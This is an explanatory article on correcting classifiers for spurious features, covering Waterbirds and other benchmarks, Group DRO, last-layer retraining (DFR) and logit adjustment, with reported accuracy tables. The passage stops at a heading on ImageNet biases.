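# Retraining the last layer and shifting logits to correct for spurious features, and when reweighting and logit adjustment are equivalent

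## What is a spurious feature, and which parts of a classifier can be changed to correct for it?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers of images and text are neural networks, and training fits their internal numbers to a large set of labelled examples. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), tries to minimise the average loss over those examples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The average loss does not distinguish a feature that determines the label from one that merely accompanies it. If the task is to name the kind of bird in a photograph, the shape of the bird is a core feature. The lake behind it is a spurious feature because it goes with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to what the label means.

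Real data contain many spurious features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, collect several examples from earlier work. In the ImageNet photograph collection, most pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most pictures of a tench show an angler holding the fish. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the scans.

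### Waterbirds and its four groups

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label $y$ is "waterbird" (seabirds and waterfowl) or "landbird", and the spurious attribute $a$ is the background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A group consists of all examples with the same label and attribute value, $g = (y, a)$. The 4795 training images therefore fall into four groups: 3498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1057 waterbirds on water.

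Some papers print these sizes with "land" and "water" mistakenly exchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues give 3498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 56 as the number of landbirds on water, and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) make the same exchange in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. In the original description, Sagawa and colleagues name waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images, and the full list of group sizes in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) agrees. Class frequencies computed from the exchanged listings are wrong because they make waterbirds the more common class.

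A rule that ignores the bird and reads only the background gets 4555 of the 4795 training images right, or 95%. It also gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. Judging a classifier therefore takes more than one number. Write $\mathrm{acc}_g$ for the accuracy on group $g$, $\pi_g$ for that group's share of the training data and $|G|$ for the number of groups. Then

$$\text{mean} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group} = \min_g \mathrm{acc}_g, \qquad \text{group-balanced} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g \mathrm{acc}_g .$$

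The Waterbirds test set puts half of each kind of bird on each background, so a plain average over its images would reflect a different mix of groups from the training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the mean by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, and later papers do the same. The three measures for two invented classifiers are as follows.

| | Share of training data | Classifier A | Classifier B |
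|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 99% | 94% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 80% | 92% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 50% | 90% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 95% | 92% |
| **Mean accuracy** | | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 50% | 90% |
| **Group-balanced accuracy** | | 81% | 92% |

Classifier A has the higher mean accuracy, although it does no better than chance on waterbirds in a forest. If it got all of them wrong, its mean would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. Real networks show the same pattern. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues had a mean test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

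### The other three benchmarks

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies a contradiction in this dataset. Entailments with a negation word form the smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

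*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) published CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with crowd-sourced annotations. The task is to spot toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. In the version in *WILDS* (2020), a suite of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data, the smallest group is toxic comments that mention "other religions" (neither Christianity nor Islam), with 520 of 133,782 test comments.

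Worst-group accuracies are not comparable between the two versions of CivilComments in use. *WILDS* combines each of eight identities with each of two labels, which gives 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Hill and colleagues, like several teams before them, merge the identities into a single attribute that records whether a comment mentions any of them, which gives four groups. The smallest group is toxic comments that mention no identity, with 12,731 training examples.

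ERM left a wide gap between mean and worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI, and *WILDS* reports 92.2% and 56.0% on CivilComments. These figures come from networks of the 2010s (ResNet-50 for images, BERT and a smaller relative of it for text). Later work mostly kept these networks so that results stay comparable. The worst-group figures are noisier than the means. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points from sampling alone for a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%.

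### Features, logits and priors

A network of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the features; ResNet-50 produces 2048 of them. A final linear layer then computes one score per class, the logit:

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k .$$

The weights $w_k$ fix how much each feature counts for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct class $y$ receives:

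$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad \ell(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose an image gets a logit of 2 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird". The probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is 0.13 if the bird is a landbird and 2.13 if it is a waterbird. Adding the same constant to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, but adding 3 to the waterbird logit alone changes the prediction to "waterbird".

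The class prior $\pi_y$ is the frequency of a class in the training data, which is 76.8% for landbirds and 23.2% for waterbirds. The group prior $\pi_g$ is the frequency of a group, as in the second column of the table above. The two priors correspond to two faults in a dataset. Class imbalance means that some classes are rarer than others. A spurious correlation means that the class frequencies change with the attribute, so that $P(y \mid a)$ differs from $P(y)$. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds make up 23.2% of all training images, but 1.6% of those with a land background and 85.2% of those with a water background.

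Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually the inverse of the frequency of its class or group. Balancing the classes this way does not remove the correlation between class and background. If every waterbird in the training set gets a weight of 3.3, the two classes have equal total weight, but 95% of each class's weight is still on examples with the matching background. The background-only rule is therefore still right on 95% of the weighted data. If the weights instead give each of the four groups a quarter of the total, that rule's accuracy falls to 50%.

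MultiNLI has a spurious correlation but no class imbalance. Each of its three classes makes up a third of the data, so class weights would have almost no effect. Yet 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the pairs without one. Idrissi and colleagues found both problems in the other three benchmarks, which makes it easy to mistake correcting class frequencies for removing a spurious correlation.

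Methods for rare classes can rely on assumptions that fail when there is a spurious feature. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the derivation of one such method, the logit-adjusted loss, assumes that each class has the same distribution of inputs in training and testing, $P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y)$. Waterbirds violates this assumption by design, since 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them in the training set and 50% do in the test set.

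### Retraining the whole network: Group DRO

The most thorough correction changes every number in the network, feature extractor included. Its best-known form is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$ for a network with parameters $\theta$. ERM and Group DRO then solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_g \pi_g L_g(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

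The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the ERM objective, but all of the Group DRO objective while they are the group with the highest loss.

Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one. At each step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one again. It then updates the network with a gradient step scaled by $q_g$. With $\eta = 0.01$, if a group's loss stays at 2, drawing from it 100 times multiplies its weight by about 7.4, before rescaling. Maintaining the weights adds less than 5% to the running time.

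Group DRO can fail when a large network fits its training data without error, because the loss is then near zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA from both Group DRO and ERM. They fixed this by keeping the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalizing large parameters much more heavily. With the heavier penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7% for Group DRO and fell to 37.8% for ERM. Small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing, so a further refinement adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds this term is eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered mean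 accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Fixed weights are the simpler alternative, and Sagawa and colleagues compared the two under the same search over settings:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Reweighting by group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

In practice, they reweighted by drawing examples from each group equally often. Fixed weights alone gave most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, fixed weights did slightly worse than no correction, apparently because they gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little.

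The same paper proves that Group DRO and reweighting can give the same solution. If the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, without separate valleys) and the parameters range over a bounded convex set, the Group DRO solution also minimises a reweighted loss for some choice of weights. Those weights need not be the inverse group frequencies, and finding them is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem. The result does not hold in general for non-convex losses. In the paper's counterexample, which has two data points, Group DRO attains a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every weighting gives 1.0. A whole neural network's loss is non-convex in its parameters, but cross-entropy for a linear layer on fixed features is convex, so the choice between Group DRO and reweighting matters less when only the last layer can be changed.

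Group DRO needs the label and the spurious attribute of every training example, but it needs neither at test time. The attribute can be approximate. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy across the original four groups was still 78.9%.

### Refitting the last layer, or only shifting the logits

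Last-layer retraining keeps $\phi$ fixed after ERM and fits new values of $w_k$ and $b_k$. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, this changes 4098 of the network's more than 20 million parameters. The ERM stage requires only class labels. Deep feature reweighting, the version that Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, refits the last layer on held-out data with equally many examples from every group, so it needs group labels only for that smaller set. If the refit is balanced by class instead, it needs only class labels.

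When applied after training, logit adjustment also leaves the weights $w_k$ unchanged. It adds one constant to each logit, commonly $-\log \pi_y$ (*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing*, 2023), which requires only class counts. On Waterbirds, this raises the waterbird logit by about 1.2 relative to the landbird logit for every image. Constants that depend on the group require attribute labels in the training data and, if they are applied after training, also the attribute of each new input or a guess at it.

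These requirements cover only the fitting. The penalty, the learning rate and when to stop training must also be chosen, and nearly all published results rely on a validation set with group labels to choose them. Idrissi and colleagues measured the effect of those labels by choosing settings on mean validation accuracy instead. Averaged over the four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for Group DRO and by 15.6 points for ERM, even though ERM does not use group labels in training.

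## How is the last layer retrained, and why can that be enough?

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the final layer on the group-labelled validation examples that most other methods use only to choose their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed it after finding that networks with poor worst-group accuracy had often still learned the core feature.

### The procedure

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the full training set, with no weights for classes or groups.
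2. Discard the final linear layer. Run each held-out example through the rest of the network and save its features $z = \phi(x)$.
3. Build a group-balanced set. Keep every held-out example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Standardise the features, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the data used for the refit.
5. Fit a new linear layer by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
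6. Do this ten times with different random balanced subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes coded as $y = \pm 1$, the fifth step solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right).$$

The sum is the cross-entropy loss, $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and a small $C$ means a strong penalty. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the loss term faster than it raises the penalty, so features of little use get zero weight. On Waterbirds the balanced set has only about 500 images for 2048 features, so a linear layer can fit the labels through chance patterns. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA.

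$C$ is the only hyperparameter of the refit. To choose it, Kirichenko and colleagues split the held-out data in half, fitted the layer on one half with each of seven values between 0.01 and 1, and kept the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted on all the held-out data.

Balancing discards data, and the ten fits use more of it because each is trained on a different random draw. MultiNLI's validation set has 82,462 sentence pairs, but its smallest group has only 613, so a balanced subset of the six groups has 3,678 pairs, less than 5% of the total. Since the classifiers are linear, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their logits, and the result is still a single layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 85% with one fit and 88.6% with the average of three, and further fits added little.

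However, averaging does not add examples to the smallest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that every other group must be cut to the size of this one, and that the few remaining examples may not represent their groups. Most of their datasets have 200 validation images, with two in the smallest of four groups, so a balanced subset would contain eight images.

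### Does the network learn the core feature?

DFR is based on the hypothesis that ordinary training extracts both the core and the spurious feature, but the last layer gives the spurious one too much weight. Hill and colleagues say the same condition applies to every form of last-layer retraining. If the feature extractor encoded only the background, no new last layer could recover the bird.

One way to test this is to remove the spurious feature from the image. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s, pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds that differed in what share of the birds had the matching background. They tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds against a uniform grey background.

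| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training data for the network in the third row included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network got most of its worst group wrong on the original images, but on grey backgrounds it came within 1.5 points of the network in the last row, which was trained only on birds with no background. The last row also shows that a low score in the middle column doesn't always mean a network has learned to link bird and background. The network trained only on birds could not have learned that link, but it still reached only 75.2% on the original images, presumably because its training images had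 no backgrounds.

The result also holds with the roles reversed, so it does not depend on backgrounds being easier to recognise than birds. When the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature, a network trained on data where the two were 100% correlated scored 36.1% on its worst group, and 92.7% when the birds were removed from the images.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the logits for a full image with those for its bird alone and its background alone. The sum of the bird and background logits closely approximated the full image's logits. A strong contribution from the background can therefore outweigh a correct contribution from the bird, and reducing the background's contribution need not affect the bird's.

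This experiment has two limitations. The network had already learned useful features from ImageNet before it was trained on Waterbirds. The experiment also changed the images and kept the old last layer, whereas DFR retrains the last layer and leaves the images unchanged.

### Decoding the core feature from Dominoes

A second set of experiments closes both gaps. It uses Dominoes images, each made of two smaller images, one above the other. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST collection, and these are very easy to tell apart. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. It shows a handwritten 7 or 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or a truck from the CIFAR-10 photographs (MNIST-CIFAR). In training, the top half agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images.

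Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 network from random weights on each version. They then froze it, fitted a logistic regression to its features on group-balanced data, and measured worst-group accuracy on test images. This procedure, which they call decoding the core feature, is essentially DFR used for measurement.

When the correlation was 100%, the original networks scored 0% on their worst group in all three datasets because they used only the top digit. Their features still contained other information. The refitted layer reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST-MNIST and also did well on MNIST-Fashion, but it reached only about 61% on MNIST-CIFAR, where guessing would give 50%.

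High decoded accuracy does not prove that the network learned the core feature in training, because features that distinguish 0 from 1 might also help distinguish other shapes. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top halves of the images and then refitted the last layer on full images. The refitted layers reached 92.5% accuracy when the bottom half was a 7 or 9, 92.1% when it was a coat or dress, and 61.4% when it was a car or truck. At 100% correlation, only the MNIST-MNIST result is clearly higher than its control. The good score on MNIST-Fashion is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis, and the poor score on MNIST-CIFAR suggests that the network had learned almost nothing about cars and trucks.

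At 99% and 95%, the decoded accuracy was higher than the control's on all three datasets and nearly matched that of a network trained and tested without the digit on top. The difference arises because a network can bring its training loss to zero without using the bottom half if the digit always matches the label, but if it doesn't in one image out of a hundred, the network has to use something else to reduce the loss on those images.

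ColorMNIST gives a finer gradation. The task is to sort digits into five classes, each usually paired with a particular colour.

| Share of digits in the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any spurious correlation, ERM scored 94.5%. So correlations of up to 95% made the predictions much worse but did little damage to the features. Stronger correlations also damaged the features, and refitting the last layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

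Group DRO provides another check, because it trains the feature extractor specifically to perform well on the worst group. If its advantage over ERM came from better features, that advantage should remain after both networks get a new last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO with early stopping. After DFR, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for Group DRO. On six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a refitted last layer. Most of Group DRO's gain therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features.

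### Why balanced data shrink the spurious weight

A last layer with only two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Let the core coordinate $c$ always equal the label $y = \pm 1$. Let the spurious coordinate $s$ equal $y$ in a share $\lambda$ of the examples and $-y$ in the rest. The layer computes the logit $\gamma_c c + \gamma_s s$ and predicts its sign. Multiplying the logit by $y$ gives the margin, which is positive if the prediction is right. The margin is $\gamma_c + \gamma_s$ where the spurious feature agrees with the label and $\gamma_c - \gamma_s$ where it does not. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, the average cross-entropy loss is

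$$L = -\lambda \log \sigma(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1 - \lambda) \log \sigma(\gamma_c - \gamma_s).$$

This formula comes from Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*. Its slope at $\gamma_s = 0$ is

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma_s}\right|_{\gamma_s = 0} = -(2\lambda - 1)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\gamma_c)\bigr).$$

When $\lambda$ is above one half, the slope is negative, so some positive weight on the spurious feature always lowers the loss, even though the core feature is never wrong. This weight makes the layer more confident on the many examples where the two features agree, which reduces the loss by more than the few examples where they disagree increase it. Solving for the best $\gamma_s$ at $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the following.

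| Core weight $\gamma_c$ | Best spurious weight, 95% correlation | Margin where $s$ is misleading | The same margin after refitting on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 2.49 | 4 |

In the first row, the layer misclassifies every example with a misleading spurious feature. When the data are balanced, $\lambda = 1/2$ and the loss has the same value at $\gamma_s$ and $-\gamma_s$. Since the loss is also convex in $\gamma_s$, its minimum is at zero, where the L1 penalty is also smallest. The last column holds the core weight fixed to isolate this effect, but a real refit changes both weights.

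Greater confidence in the core feature does not replace balancing. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best spurious weight falls only to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, which is about 1.47 in this example. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, only the ratio $\gamma_s / \gamma_c$ goes to zero, although they write that the spurious weight itself does.

The sketch assumes that core and spurious information reach the last layer through separate coordinates. To test how closely real networks match this assumption, Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the features with sizeable weights. On Waterbirds, 135 features mattered for the bird, 72 for the background and 6 for both. On CelebA, the counts were 149, 134 and 12. Removing the shared features from the Waterbirds network lowered its score for predicting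 the bird from 0.83 to 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the separation is good but incomplete. They are less confident that the features separate on MultiNLI and CivilComments, because removing a negation from a sentence can change its meaning.

They also measured the weights directly in small networks trained on strings of $+1$ and $-1$. The label was the product of certain entries, and the spurious feature was the product of a smaller set. Before the refit, the mean last-layer weight was 1.53 for core neurons and 0.97 for spurious ones. Refitting on balanced data lowered these to 0.57 and 0.01 but raised their ratio from 1.6 to 57. Refitting on the original, correlated data raised the ratio only to 3.6, so balancing accounts for most of the change.

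### From rare classes to spurious features

Researchers had already tried keeping the features and replacing the classifier for a different problem, long-tailed recognition, in which a few classes have many training examples and most have few. ImageNet-LT, a standard benchmark, has 1000 classes with 5 to 1280 images each. The usual remedy was to rebalance the data or the loss while training the whole network. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), Kang, Xie and colleagues asked whether this improved the features or only moved the boundaries between classes.

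Their classifier retraining starts with ordinary training. It then freezes the feature extractor, resets the last layer to random values and trains that layer for ten epochs (passes through the data) with class-balanced sampling, which picks a class at random and then an image from it. On ImageNet-LT, with a ResNeXt-50 network, overall accuracy rose from 44.4% to 49.5%. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% for classes with fewer than 20 images, but fell from 65.9% to 61.5% for classes with more than 100.

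Retraining more of the network in the second stage lowered accuracy. Retraining everything gave 46.3%, or 48.8% with a lower learning rate, and retraining the last block of layers along with the classifier gave 48.9%. Class-balanced sampling from the start gave 45.1%. Of the sampling schemes Kang and colleagues tried for the first stage, unbalanced sampling produced the best features.

They traced the fault to the length of the weight vectors $w_k$. After ordinary training, common classes had longer vectors and therefore larger logits, but after the balanced refit the lengths were nearly equal. Dividing each $w_k$ by a power of its own length, without retraining, worked almost as well (49.4%). So for rare classes, much of the correction comes from rescaling each class's logit. Rescaling is not enough to correct for a spurious feature, because the weights within each $w_k$ have to change relative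 to one another.

Classifier retraining is still used for rare classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that retraining recovers accuracy on these classes even when the first stage uses a loss that already adjusts for class frequencies.

Kirichenko and colleagues made three main changes so the method would work against spurious features. They balanced groups instead of classes, since balancing classes leaves a spurious correlation in place. They added the L1 penalty, where Kang and colleagues had used no regularisation. They refitted on held-out data, because the features a network computes for the few waterbirds on land in its training data may not be shared by new waterbirds on land.

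They also discarded surplus examples from the large groups, whereas Kang and colleagues had sampled repeatedly from the small classes. With careful regularisation, Sagawa and colleagues had achieved most of Group DRO's gain on Waterbirds using group-balanced sampling. Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that such sampling does not produce robust classifiers is therefore too strong as a general rule.

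## Does it match retraining the whole network?

On the four standard benchmarks, DFR did about as well as methods that train the whole network, though not on every dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues published this comparison in 2022, using a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Each pair of figures gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy, in per cent.

| | ERM | Subsampling | Group DRO | SSA | DFR |
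|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels used for fitting | none | training set | training set | validation set | validation set |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 89.1 / – | 91.4 / 93.5 | 89.0 / 92.2 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 85.6 / – | 88.9 / 92.9 | 89.8 / 92.8 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 68.9 / – | 77.7 / 81.4 | 76.6 / 79.9 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | – | 69.9 / 88.9 | 69.9 / 88.2 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

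Subsampling trains the whole network by ERM on a random subset with the same number of examples from each group. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses the validation set's group labels to predict group labels for the training set, then trains the network with the predicted labels.

DFR has fewer group labels than subsampling and Group DRO, but it fits its last layer on validation examples that they use only to choose their settings. This gives it more data to fit, so its 1.5-point lead over Group DRO on Waterbirds can't be attributed only to leaving the feature extractor unchanged. SSA is a closer comparison because it has the same labels as DFR and also trains on the validation set. DFR was 3.9 points ahead of SSA on Waterbirds and 0.2 ahead on CivilComments, but 1.5 behind on CelebA and 1.9 behind on MultiNLI.

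Kirichenko and colleagues also tested DFR with the same data and labels that Group DRO gets, refitting the last layer on a group-balanced part of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments, below Group DRO on all four. They attribute the shortfall to refitting on rare examples that the feature extractor had already trained on. When they kept the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only for the refit, worst-group accuracy was 89.9%, 89.0%, 73.0% and 66.5%. This matched Group DRO on CelebA but trailed it by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, 4.7 on MultiNLI and 3.4 on CivilComments.

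Differences of one or two percentage points mean little because published results for the same method vary by as much. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in the table above, 90.6% in the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, and 89.9% in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on another correction method. *SAGE* also lists 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA, but these match the 2022 results down to the standard deviations, so they are probably reprinted rather than new evidence.

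DFR lowers mean accuracy. On Waterbirds it fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, so the model made about three times as many errors on data with the training set's mix of groups. Mean accuracy also fell by 4.0 points on CelebA, 4.9 on CivilComments and 0.7 on MultiNLI. The drops with Group DRO were similar, at 4.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.4 on CelebA, 3.2 on CivilComments and 1.4 on MultiNLI. The size of the drop depends on the data used for the refit. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted on the Waterbirds training set, mean accuracy was still 97.0%, with a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%.

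### Where the saving in computation comes from

DFR still needs one full ERM training run, and a single run of Group DRO takes hardly longer than that. DFR saves time in the search for good settings. Group DRO requires training the network again for every combination of settings, and Izmailov and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the penalty on large parameters and the constant $C$ that adjusts for group size. DFR reuses the saved features, so trying another penalty only means fitting another logistic regression. After extracting the features, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor. If the network is already trained, DFR only requires extracting the features and refitting the last layer.

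DFR also makes the ERM settings matter less. Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight networks on Waterbirds with different learning rates, penalties, batch sizes and image augmentation. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the refit and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The worst of the eight networks gained almost 64 points. Poor ERM settings could still lower worst-group accuracy after the refit by about five points, which is more than the gap between DFR and Group DRO.

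Hill and colleagues describe last-layer retraining as giving much of the benefit of full fine-tuning at a fraction of the cost. When the only balanced data are a small held-out set, retraining more of the network can even do harm. Kirichenko and colleagues reset different parts of an ERM network to random values and retrained them on the balanced validation data:

| Part retrained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
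|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The test in the last row is unfairly hard because it discards everything the network learned from ImageNet. A fairer test is to fine-tune a whole ImageNet network on the balanced validation data, without using the training set. That network reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points less than DFR on each. A few hundred balanced images are enough to fit a last layer on good features, but they are a poor substitute for the full training set when the features must change too.

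### Better features or a better last layer?

On five datasets, Group DRO had almost no advantage left over ERM once Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of both networks, even though they had tuned only Group DRO for worst-group accuracy. They also retrained the last layers of many Group DRO networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. This greatly improved networks that had trained for too long, so those networks had kept the core feature but weighted it badly. It did not improve the best Group DRO networks, whose last layers were apparently close to optimal already.

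Waterbirds is a weak test of whether Group DRO learns better features, because most of the useful features come from pretraining. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% after a refit, compared with 92.9% when it was first trained on Waterbirds. For ConvNext Large, a bigger convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are classes in that collection. ERM and Group DRO therefore start with nearly all the features they need, and similar results after a refit are weak evidence of what either has learned. CelebA is a more informative test, since Kirichenko and colleagues got only 73.1% from the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 but 88.3% after ERM training on CelebA.

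The starting point mattered much more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained ResNet-50s by ERM from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and then refitted the last layer:

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 86% | 28% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet with labels | 94% | 88% | 44% |

Pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by 38 points on Waterbirds and by 16 on FMOW, a set of satellite images labelled by land use and grouped by region of the world. Replacing ERM with a specialised training method, by contrast, never added more than one or two points after the refit. Three methods of pretraining without labels also worked well, though pretraining with labels was best overall. Pretraining matters less on CelebA, probably because its training set is more than thirty times the size of the one for Waterbirds.

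Architecture also made a large difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, including convolutional networks and vision transformers (networks that split an image into patches and relate them to one another). They saw no systematic difference between the two types. On both datasets, a network's mean accuracy before the refit predicted its worst-group accuracy afterwards almost perfectly. The relationship was weaker on FMOW and weaker still on a set of chest X-rays, where refitting often did not help. With ConvNext Large, ERM followed by DFR reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, well above Group DRO's results with a ResNet-50. A better network can therefore improve worst-group accuracy more than a specialised training method does, but these results don't show that Group DRO would do worse than DFR on the same ConvNext.

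Two networks with equal accuracy can encode different information. DFR leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so the features still encode the background, and a classifier later trained on them with correlated data can start using it again. Group DRO can change the feature extractor, but *BiasFlow* (2026), a paper on monitoring what the features encode, notes that high worst-group accuracy does not prove that the features no longer encode the spurious attribute. Ordinary training can also weaken the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues found that gender became harder to predict from the features of many networks during training on CelebA, but they found no consistent change for the background in Waterbirds.

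### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Each of the four benchmarks has one known spurious attribute and a few groups. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried refitting the last layer to correct two biases in networks trained on ImageNet, where the spurious features are less clearly separated from the rest of the image.

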